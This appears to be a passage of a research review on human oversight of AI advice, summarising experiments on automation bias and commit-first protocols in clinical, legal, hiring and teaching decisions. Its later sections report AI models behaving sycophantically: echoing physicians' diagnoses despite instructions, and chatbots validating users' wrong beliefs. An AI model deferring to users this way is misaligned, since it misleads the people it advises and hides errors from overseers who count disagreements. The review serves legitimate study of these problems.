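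The group that had judged first then saw the AI's wrong rating, and only 43% of them gave the right answer when they confirmed or changed their judgement. In the group that had seen the AI's rating first, 34% gave the right answer at the same step. The difference wasn't significant (V = 0.09), so committing to an answer first had improved people's judgements, but most of that improvement was lost once they saw the AI's rating.

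Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's wrong rating, while 32 ended up with the right one. The remaining 32 must have settled on "medium", the only other option. The wrong advice seems to have made people unsure more than it persuaded them. In a real office, falling back on "medium" could still be useful if it sent the case to someone else, but it would be a poor final decision.

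In the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 Spanish speakers nine easier cases, each with five clear witness statements. The AI was wrong in three. Participants who judged these three cases before seeing the AI's rating were again more accurate. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, for instance, this group put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had already seen the rating. However, when participants confirmed or changed the AI's rating, 31% of the group that judged first and 30% of the other group got all three cases where the AI was wrong right (V = 0.02).

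An earlier experiment by Green and Chen gave a more favourable result. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they asked people to estimate, from 0 to 100, the probability that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. As Agudo and colleagues describe it, people were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's and then gave a final one. They were less accurate when they saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all.

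The two findings may be compatible. On a scale from 0 to 100, moving partway towards imperfect advice often brings someone closer to the truth, because the average of two estimates tends to be more accurate than either one. Agudo and colleagues scored the final decision on three options and looked separately at cases with wrong advice, where moving to the middle counts as an error. Committing to an answer first may therefore suit forecasting better than catching a particular mistake.

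People who answer first can also ignore advice that they should take. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and learned that the computer was right 68% of the time. Only a minority changed their predictions. If the computer was more accurate than they were, they would have done better to follow it, even though keeping their own answers looks like resistance to automation bias.

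Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, with the AI as a second opinion, and having an auditor or committee settle disagreements. This would at least preserve the person's first judgement, which the experiments showed was better when the AI was wrong. But the auditor or committee would have to review every disagreement, and with a very accurate model nearly all of them would be the person's mistakes.

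### Warnings and responsibility

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested whether employers could tell reviewers to be careful instead of using forcing. They ran a simulated hiring task with 93 people, 90% of them full-time students. Each participant selected five of ten applicants rated by a dashboard, first for a marketing job and then for a job managing a psychosocial facility. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

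One group received a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15 detailed pages, while the control group opened 8 (d = 0.67). In the second, it spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds for the control group (d = 0.63). The groups did not differ significantly on several other measures of checking.

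The warned group did not choose significantly better applicants. On average, they picked 4.39 of the five suitable ones in each task, while the control group picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. But the warned participants rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 against the control group's 3.72, so a manager who relied on reviewers' own reports would have concluded that the warning worked.

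Another group learned that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. They didn't check more or choose better than the control group. Kupfer and colleagues suspect that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder adds little.

The task was too easy to test either instruction well, since every group averaged more than four out of five. Participants who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.49 for the pages where the errors could be found. This may be because checking helped them or because more capable people check more. The warning made participants pay more attention to the applicants but did not measurably improve their choices.

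### Plans and drafts from language models

A language model's output often runs to several pages, and a reviewer may have to judge the approach as well as the facts. If the reviewer had to write a full answer first, most of the time saved by using the model would be lost. Researchers have therefore tried smaller steps that make people think about the model's reasoning.

One technique is to leave out part of the explanation. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in 2025 with samples of 264 and 210 people, and Ghosh and colleagues count the work among the approaches that have reduced overreliance. Another technique is to make people work out intermediate steps before they see the full output. Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues tried several techniques with novice programmers in 2025, and Ghosh and colleagues report that this one was the most effective, although the aim was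 to help the programmers learn.

Ghosh and colleagues tested questions about an AI's plan, the list of steps it sets out before writing a draft. They gave 214 people in the UK and US five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, reorganising the minutes of a council meeting and summarising a news article. The researchers had used GPT-4o to prepare a plan and a matching draft for each task. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps) that carried through into the draft.

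Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's questions, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether participants had identified the error in their feedback, or correctly reported none. In one group, participants chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in proposing it. In another, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, while the control group clicked "Proceed".

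The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance and the what-if group the highest, a significant but small difference (V = 0.19). The assumptions group also gave more accurate feedback than the what-if group (V = 0.12). Answering both sets of questions gave no significant benefit over answering one. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But no set of questions produced significantly less overreliance than clicking "Proceed", so the experiment gives stronger evidence that assumptions questions work better than what-if questions than that any of the questions work better than none.

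A second analysis, which adjusts for differences among the participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. Adjusted accuracy was 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the control group and 58% in the what-if group. The odds of an accurate answer in the assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the control group. This is the opposite of the main result, though Ghosh and colleagues call the two consistent.

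They may have coded the outcome backwards. The difference between the tasks also reverses. In the raw results, people did worse on the tasks with planted errors, but in the adjusted analysis they did better on them. If the coding is reversed, the assumptions questions may have worked better than the control after all. But the adjusted comparisons with the control are also inconsistent, with a p-value of 0.002 in one and 0.33 in another. Someone would need to rerun the analysis before a company relied on it.

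The content of the questions may also explain the difference. GPT-4o wrote the assumptions questions for each step and offered possible assumptions to choose from, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. The assumptions group therefore received specific information about the plan that the what-if group didn't. That information could have improved people's feedback by hinting at where to look, even if argument analysis, the skill the questions were meant to exercise, didn't contribute.

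Interviews with twelve other people suggest how the questions can help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information missing from the source material. Other participants returned to source documents they had barely looked at. A forcing step should prompt this kind of checking in these cases, because the evidence was available and the participants could understand it.

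Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. The clearest mismatch was that they rated the combined questions most helpful, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. According to the paper's abstract, users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. Of the twelve interviewees, six preferred the assumptions questions and four the what-if questions.

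People can also doubt an answer without rejecting it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the model's responses. People who kept most of it out of their work tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted, while those who included more of it skipped that reading and copied large passages.

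Some of the heavy reliers hesitated over a false answer because they noticed that something might be wrong, but they checked it by asking the same model follow-up questions and then accepted it. A forcing step that consists only of "are you sure?" could easily lead to the same behaviour. Sending the reviewer to evidence that the model didn't write would help more.

Liu and colleagues did not test cognitive forcing, and their results are correlational. They propose that software could detect these patterns and interrupt only the people who show them. This would spare careful users, but it would also never interrupt a reviewer who reads closely and still can't recognise an error.

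### Where the experiments fall short of real oversight

Errors were common in all of these experiments. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals and a third of the criminal cases, and three of the five writing plans were faulty, so participants who grew suspicious were often right. Someone reviewing a model that errs once in a hundred cases would find far fewer errors by being suspicious, and none of these studies shows whether a forcing step would keep that person checking.

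Participants also didn't have time to get used to the forcing step, because the meal experiment took 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour. Someone who thinks about the question at first may click through it by reflex after hundreds of tasks.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 participants and excluded 49 who had repeatedly chosen to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate. This makes sense in an experiment about thinking, since those people had probably not tried. But inattentive people are among the biggest concerns for oversight. A hospital or company can't exclude its least attentive reviewers from the results, and they may be the ones who find the quickest way round a forcing step.

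Taking part in an experiment can make people more careful. Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for high-quality feedback, and participants knew they were there to judge the output. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, only 17% of participants accepted the AI's wrong rating. Officials who use the real RisCanvi disagree with it 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the second also covers correct ratings, but they give little reason to assume that officials are as independent as the volunteers.

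Most of the tasks had one right answer, which made overreliance easy to count. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies mainly used multiple-choice decisions like these. An essay or a piece of software can have errors in many places, or be unsuitable even when every detail is correct. Ghosh and colleagues came closer to that kind of work, but they planted one error in each faulty plan and checked whether people found it. They also had no group that wrote the documents without AI, so the study can't show whether participants could have done the work themselves.

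In the meal experiment, participants working without the AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI misread and in only about 40% of the others, a figure inferred from the averages. The meals that the AI misread were therefore, if anything, slightly easier for people. This favours cognitive forcing, because participants could often find the right answer themselves once they had a reason to look for it. But a much stronger model is more likely to fail on problems that its overseer would also get wrong.

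## Experiments on clinical and other professional decisions

Bad advice often misleads doctors, even though they have training that online volunteers lack and answer for their decisions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some deliberately wrong. The radiologists, including the most experienced, were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

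*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the research on AI and diagnosis and finds better evidence for AI's benefits than for its misleading doctors. In a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening, for instance, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The evidence that AI misleads doctors comes from studies that are smaller or have weaker designs. In one of them, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

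### How often experts abandon a right answer

Average accuracy can improve even when some experts abandon correct answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted such cases in pathology. Twenty-eight specialists, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

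In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They went from right to wrong in 38 of these cases and from wrong to right in 29. The paper's 7% figure for automation bias is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. The rate must be higher among estimates where the AI was wrong.

The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when the AI's figure moved someone's estimate across the threshold that matters for the patient's test, the change was harmful slightly more often than helpful.

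Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. After these changes, estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. They did not test that difference for significance, and with 19 widely scattered errors in each condition, it could easily be chance. The evidence that people relied on the AI more when rushed is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its figure) to 1 (adopting it), participants averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without, a significant difference. More experienced participants relied on it less.

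Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts often disagree about tumour-cell percentages, and no group in the study estimated the same images twice without help. Nobody knows, therefore, how often these specialists would have crossed the threshold without the AI. They gave the AI's figure about half the weight, which is also a reasonable way to treat a second opinion of similar quality.

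### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The pathologists saw the AI's answers two weeks after giving their own, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when someone commits to an answer and immediately sees a different one. Schlicker and colleagues, who proposed the two tests of successful oversight, studied this directly, using an AI that got steadily worse.

The 48 participants, all of whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last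 ten sounds with the picture of a different recording, as another sign that something had broken.

Half the participants followed a commitment-first protocol and rated their confidence before and after they saw the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer just before they heard the recording.

The doctors' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, while the AI worked, they would have done better by copying it every time. From the second block onwards, once the AI failed, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided baseline, which came from the first answers of the commitment-first group.

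Committing to an answer first made no difference overall. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, the commitment-first group got 52% right and the AI-first group 65%. Because there were only two options, every error meant accepting the AI's wrong advice. The overreliance rate was therefore 48% in the commitment-first group and 35% in the AI-first group.

The change in results across the four blocks differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.037). The gap in the last block alone is less certain. A simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 points worse for the commitment-first group to 2 points better. This is weak evidence that forcing did harm, but fairly good evidence that it did not help much in the block where participants most needed help.

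After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly whether they had noticed changes in the system, 18 said yes, ten in the AI-first group and eight in the commitment-first group.

That is surprising, because a commitment-first protocol lets people compare each of their answers with the AI's. Someone who was right on 80% of the sounds, for example, would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten and eight of the last ten. If the AI were 96% accurate and the errors were independent, fewer than one in 5,000 blocks of ten would contain eight or more disagreements. The participants' answers contained strong evidence of a malfunction, but the screen showed them one case at a time and never displayed a count of disagreements.

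### Why they doubted themselves

The commitment-first group's unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but participants became less and less sure of their first answers. Their confidence had clearly fallen by the third block, and their trust in the AI only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

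For any single heart sound, that would have been sensible. If the AI were 96% accurate and the doctor 80%, the AI would be wrong in only about one in seven disagreements. The mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure as disagreements became more frequent. This mistake was easy to make because more disagreements could also mean that the recordings had become harder, and participants received no feedback on which answers were right.

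If this explanation is correct, the forcing step worked and oversight failed later. These participants had listened to the case and often had the right answer, but then gave it up. Making them think harder about the heart sound would not have helped, because they lacked a reason to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, though. Everyone heard the same 96% figure, so there is no comparison with people who expected a less accurate AI. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, and no group worked with an AI that stayed reliable. Confidence might therefore have fallen because people were tired, or because they had learned from 40 heart sounds how difficult the task is.

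The mismatched sound and picture matter less for this part of the argument, because confidence had already fallen before the last block. But they make the last block's accuracy hard to interpret. Participants puzzled by the mismatch might have turned to the AI to resolve it, and the commitment-first group had already struggled with it once before seeing the AI's answer.

There is also a statistical reason to doubt that confidence fell faster than trust. The comparison is based on the block in which each decline became statistically significant. Trust ratings varied much more than confidence ratings, with standard deviations of 0.91 and 0.34 in the first block, so a decline in trust takes longer to reach significance. Over the whole experiment, with both groups combined, people's confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust fell by 0.37.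 Schlicker and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

Whatever the cause, people's skill stayed fairly steady while their confidence in it fell. A follow-up that varied the advertised accuracy and included an AI that never failed would be simple to run. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to watch for malfunctions, since they can see patterns across many patients that one doctor can't. A commitment-first protocol could supply the data for this even if it doesn't help the individual doctor, because a sudden rise in disagreements with the AI across a whole department would be hard to attribute to one doctor performing badly.

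### Doctors who see how the patients fare

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors feedback after every patient, but the doctors still didn't learn that the AI was wrong.

The 223 doctors in the analysis, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another, imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a fictitious new drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because patients in both groups recovered at the same rates. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

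| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

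The doctors followed the labels in both experiments, in both their actions and their later beliefs. In the first, they withheld a drug from many patients it would have helped, and in the second, they came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

Their ratings were almost the same in the two experiments, although the drug worked in only one of them. For the "highly sensitive" patients, the ratings were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. The doctors may have judged the drug mainly by how their treated patients did and paid little attention to the untreated ones. Their own choices also made treated and untreated patients harder to compare, because a doctor who treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients in the second experiment left only six or seven of them untreated.

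If so, the doctors had all the evidence on the screen and weighed it badly. A prompt to pause before each decision would probably not fix that. A step that made them compare treated with untreated patients might. But Vinas and colleagues did not test any forcing design, and they always showed the AI's label first.

It is unclear how much this effect depended on the labels coming from an AI, because any official-looking label might have produced it. Doctors who considered this AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely in their treatment decisions. No group received the same labels from a different source, and the researchers had already found the same pattern in members of the public without stressing that the classification came from an AI.

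Vinas and colleagues accept that a doctor who knows nothing else about a disease can reasonably defer to a classification, but they argue that the ratings, at least, should have followed the recoveries. It is also somewhat uncertain whether the participants were doctors, since they were recruited through an online survey platform and reported their own profession.

### Does the order of advice matter?

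Other experiments on the timing of advice have had conflicting results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. Recording a reading first seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the AI, with no sign that it made them better at telling when the AI was wrong.

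In a larger experiment on psychiatric decisions, Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who judged the risk of violence with help from a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the designs reduced the AI's influence, and the failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition. This fits the claim by Buçinca and colleagues that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking, although their own data supported it only weakly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't mention whether the participants were clinicians, so the result may not apply to psychiatrists.

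The best result for cognitive forcing comes from a study of trainee teachers. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomly assigned 240 trainees from one Chinese university to three groups. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer was correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement and proposed calling on pupils at random.

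One group recorded an answer before seeing an AI recommendation, a second saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half the recommendations were misleading.

| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, the trainees who answered first did about as well as those who had no AI, while those who saw the advice first did significantly worse. The benefit of answering first lasted through the final decision. Among Yan's trainees, misleading advice changed a right answer to a wrong one in only about 10% of cases. In the criminal-case experiments by Agudo and colleagues, by contrast, people who judged first lost most of their advantage once they saw the AI's rating.

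Answering first did not seem to reduce accuracy when the advice was good, but the study was too small to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for that comparison runs from 40% lower odds of a right answer to 13% higher. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and the same seven experts reviewed both the answer key and the misleading recommendations. However, the main result hardly changed when Yan put back the people excluded for rushing or failing an attention check.

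### Why the results are weaker than in the first online studies

Low statistical power accounts for some of the difference. In the meal experiment, forcing improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 0.66 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups of 24, the group size in Schlicker and colleagues' study, would detect an effect that large only about 60% of the time. Their finding of no overall benefit is therefore not strong evidence against a moderate benefit. But low power doesn't explain why the commitment-first group did worse in the last block, and it is a poor explanation for why three designs all failed with 373 people.

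The comparison groups also differed. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately could copy it without studying the photograph. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI-first group still had to listen to the recording, classify it and rate their confidence on every trial. They were already doing much of what a forcing step is supposed to make people do, so committing to an answer first could add less. The same step might make a bigger difference in an ordinary workplace, where a reviewer can approve an output without opening it.

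The studies also differed in the evidence people could go back to. The ingredient that the AI missed was visible in the photograph, and Yan's trainees could reread the scenario. A second look at either could show which answer was better, but a doctor who replays a heart sound hears the same ambiguous noise. This agrees with the finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people catch more errors when errors are easy to check. Yan's trainees also had to commit to a reason as well as a plan, which may have given them something more substantial to compare with the AI's answer than a choice between "normal" and "abnormal".

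Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the results of the heart sound experiment. In most of the experiment, participants working alone did better than the AI, so they could have caught many of its errors but did not.

The AI's apparent authority is the most likely reason for this, though the evidence is indirect. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) shows how much the presentation of advice can affect decisions. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

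The clinicians faced no extra steps or delays. If softer advice protects people's judgement that well, designers could try it before they add forcing steps that slow everyone down. Softer advice probably works better in cases like this one, where people decide well on their own, than in cases where they need the AI's answer.

### When the AI is better than the clinician

The heart-sound experiment mostly tested people who were more accurate than their AI, the reverse of supervising a stronger model. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation, although it did not test forcing. In the study, 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 ear images, first alone and then, three months later, with the answers of an AI that was right on 95 of them. The last column of the table shows how often clinicians switched to the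 AI's answer when it differed from their original one.

| | Alone | With AI | Accepted the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

Every group improved substantially, but none matched the AI. The professors, who knew the most and resisted the AI the most, ended up less accurate than the senior residents.

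The clinicians' objections were still of some use. Their original diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times, and they rejected its answer in 104 of these cases. They were right in 33 of those rejections (about 32%). The AI misread five images, which gave the 13 clinicians 65 chances to correct it, so they corrected about half of its errors. They were wrong in the other 71 rejections, and the AI had been right in most of those cases. If a rejection had only sent the image to a colleague, those 71 mistakes would have done little harm.

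The AI's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated. The same two specialists labelled both the training and test images, so the AI could have learned their labelling habits as well as the diseases. Yi and colleagues also excluded images on which the two disagreed, which removed the cases where an overseer's second opinion might have mattered most.

In open-ended diagnosis, doctors have lost even more accuracy by not following a stronger model. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of GPT-4, now several generations old, in which doctors with access to the model scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis before consulting the model could increase this loss if it made them more attached to their own answer.

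The ear study also suggests that a forced first answer may involve little thought. Clinicians had up to a minute for each image, but when they worked without AI, they took a median of three seconds.

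## Experiments with persuasive and sycophantic model outputs

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance. A language model tailors its answer to the user, which creates two problems for a commitment-first protocol. A persuasive model may lead someone to abandon a correct first answer. For example, a lawyer who rightly doubts a clause in a contract may drop the objection after reading three confident paragraphs defending the clause. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, may also confirm a wrong first answer. If the lawyer's doubt is mistaken, typing it into the chat may produce a well-argued memo in support.

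### Physicians who answered first

The best evidence on the second problem comes from a trial that was not designed to study it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a customised version of GPT-4 and an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

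One group of 27 pasted the case into the AI and could read its analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, and then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI gave its own analysis, followed by a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one. The physicians then kept or revised their answers.

The AI-first group scored 85% on average. The group that answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores wasn't significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points against), but Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a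 patient most directly. So answering first had no measurable advantage and may have made the most important decisions worse.

The AI alone averaged 87% over 30 sampled answers. Its median was 89.5%, which is probably where the 90% in the paper's abstract comes from. Neither group of physicians did better than the AI.

During the sessions, the facilitator noticed signs that what the physician pasted in was influencing the AI's analysis. Everett and colleagues then sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and compared the AI's diagnoses with the physicians' first answers. The AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases (14 of 29) when it had received those answers, and in 3% (1 of 29) when it had received only the case. A simple test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The AI's proposed next steps overlapped completely with the physician's in 52% and 24% of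 cases, respectively.

This happened even though the system prompt told the model to work independently. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes the instruction to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input", but that input was in the same message as the case. A language model generates its answer from all the text it receives, so an instruction to ignore part of that text may not work.

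Everett and colleagues chose this comparison after the trial. It measures how much the two lists overlapped, but not how often the AI repeated a wrong diagnosis. The AI offered five diagnoses, so it could include the physician's three and still add two more. The comparison shows that a match between the lists was weak evidence that the physician was right. Yet 97% of the group that answered first agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

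### How an echo weakens the comparison

A small calculation shows what overseers lose when a model defers to them. In this example, a person and a model each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time on its own, and their errors are independent. The model is then given the person's answers and adopts them in half of the cases where the two would have disagreed.

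| | Model answers independently | Model adopts half of the conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Disagreements | 340 | 170 |
| Person's errors that a disagreement exposes | 270 of 300 | 135 of 300 |
| Both wrong when the answers match | 30 of 660 (4.5%) | 165 of 830 (20%) |

Each remaining disagreement is as informative as before, since the model is still wrong in about 21% of them. But matching answers become less reliable, and the person has no reason to check them again. If the model always adopted the person's answer, the two would always agree and would be wrong in 30% of cases.

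A model that repeats its users' answers also makes records of disagreement unreliable. A hospital that counts disagreements between its staff and its AI to find out whether the AI has started to fail would see fewer than it should.

### Sycophancy and the search for errors

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how a sycophantic model can mislead even a perfectly rational user. The user has seen some data, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d₀). They tell a chatbot their current guess, h\*, and ask for more evidence. An unbiased source would supply evidence that doesn't depend on the guess, and enough of it would lead the user to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supplies the kind of example, d₁, that one would expect if h\* were true. If the user takes this for independent evidence, then on average

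E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The average is taken over the guesses that users might make and the examples they might receive. It means that a group of such users gets no closer to the truth, while each user keeps receiving examples that fit their own guess and becomes more certain of it. The user only needs to be mistaken about how the chatbot chose the evidence, not biased or lazy.

Batista and Griffiths tested this online with 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind a sequence of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and how sure they were, and the AI, a version of GPT-5.1, then gave them another sequence. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and receives 8-10-12 learns nothing about whether the guess is right, because that sequence fits both the guess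 and the real rule.

| How the AI behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Took sequences from a fixed list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

Batista and Griffiths found that a chatbot with no special instructions was no more useful than one told to confirm people's guesses, and it inflated their confidence about as much. People did best with evidence that didn't depend on their guess. Even a chatbot told to contradict them helped less than a fixed list.

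More people dropped out of the fixed-list group than any other, with 16% giving no final confidence rating. Even if all of them had failed to find the rule, the success rate would still have been roughly 25%. A bigger limitation is that the task took about five minutes and had little in common with professional work.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) describes a more realistic experiment, in which 24 undergraduates tried to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. For each program, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot, a different one each time. One chatbot was instructed to validate the user's beliefs. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistaken beliefs.

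Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a result not significantly different from no improvement. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them.

Bo and colleagues made students write down their ideas first because, in pilot sessions, users who asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, revealed little about their own beliefs, and the two chatbots behaved much the same. A separate test supports this explanation. When a question contained a misconception, an automated judge preferred the corrective chatbot's answer for accuracy 68% of the time and the sycophantic chatbot's 23% of the time. For open questions, the figures were 52.5% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The sycophantic instructions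 did most of their harm after users disclosed a wrong belief, and a commitment-first protocol encourages users to disclose their beliefs if it runs inside the chat.

The gap between the chatbots is probably larger than most users would encounter. Bo and colleagues deliberately made one chatbot sycophantic and gave the other help that ordinary assistants lack, from another model that had the solutions and passed on a list of the student's misconceptions. All the students wrote hypotheses, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without writing them.

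Everett and colleagues trace sycophancy to a training method that rewards answers people rate highly, since raters tend to like agreement. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o fits this explanation. As Bo and colleagues recount, the company withdrew an update in April 2025 for being excessively sycophantic, and blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study in which users who simply stated a wrong opinion got models to agree with it 64% of the time on average, with rates from 47% to 95% across seven model families. Newer models may behave differently, but people who design a review process shouldn't rely on that.

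### Hiding the person's answer from the model

The remedy is to make the model answer before it receives the person's answer. Software can enforce this by storing the person's answer outside the conversation, sending the model only the case, saving the model's reply and then showing the person both answers. The person and the model can answer in either order or at the same time, as long as neither has the other's answer beforehand.

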